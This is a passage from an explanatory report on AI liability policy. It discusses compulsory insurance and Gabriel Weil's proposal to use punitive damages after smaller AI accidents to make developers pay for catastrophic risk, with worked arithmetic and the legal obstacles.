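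If a legislature required insurance that nobody sells, it would in effect ban the activity. That might be acceptable for tests of the most dangerous models but not for an agent that orders office supplies. A law could instead require more insurance as a system's capabilities grow, and let developers pool their risks as nuclear operators do. The EU directive doesn't require insurance, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

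### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover and might leave no working court to award damages. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) addresses these in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). Courts would award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, so that the firm pays for the larger risk while it still can.

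Suppose the same faulty system also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. The company's expected loss from the disaster covers only $1 million of the $10 million in expected harm, which leaves $9 million unpaid. To recover that through the smaller accident, a court would have to add

> $9 million ÷ 0.1 = $90 million

to the $10 million in ordinary damages. The company can afford $100 million. Before any accident, it would expect to lose $10 million from the smaller accident and up to $1 million from the disaster, so a $5 million precaution against both would now be an easy choice.

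To calculate the award, the court would have to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the real chance is one in 10,000, the right addition is $9 million, and $90 million is ten times too much. Experts would disagree by at least a factor of ten. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would relax. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. The award in this example is exactly nine times the ordinary damages, but it would have to be 18 times if the smaller accident had a one-in-20 chance.

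The Hugging Face breach is the kind of accident Weil has in mind because it did limited damage but revealed a serious weakness. His proposal would give OpenAI's competitors a reason to fix the same weakness before they were breached too. It would also give every developer a stronger reason to conceal small accidents, because admitting to one could cost far more than the damage it did. Punitive damages would therefore need to be paired with a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment larger than what a developer could save by hiding one.
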